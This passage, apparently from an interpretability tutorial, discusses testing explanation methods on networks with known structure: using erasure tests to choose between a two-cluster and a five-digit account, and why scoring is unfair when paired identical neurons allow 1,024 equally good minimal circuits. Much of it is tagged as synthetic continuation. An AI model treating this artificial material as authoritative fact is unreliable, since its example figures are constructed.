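out of a maximum of 2.32. The method appears to have missed more than half of the digit information. But these clusters are exactly right if the second round of training left the network with only two detectors for even digits, like the network described above.

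The erasure test can help decide between the two-cluster and five-digit explanations if the researcher erases only the differences within each cluster. If accuracy falls by more than the baseline, the two-cluster explanation is probably incomplete. If it doesn't, there is little reason to prefer the five-digit explanation just because the network was once trained to name the digits.

A score can be unfair even when the builder knows the network's components exactly. In the network with two identical neurons per digit, the builder might record one of the 1,024 smallest circuits as the correct answer. A method that returned one of these circuits at random would match only five of the ten recorded neurons on average, even though its circuit works equally well. The builder could avoid this by accepting either neuron from each pair.
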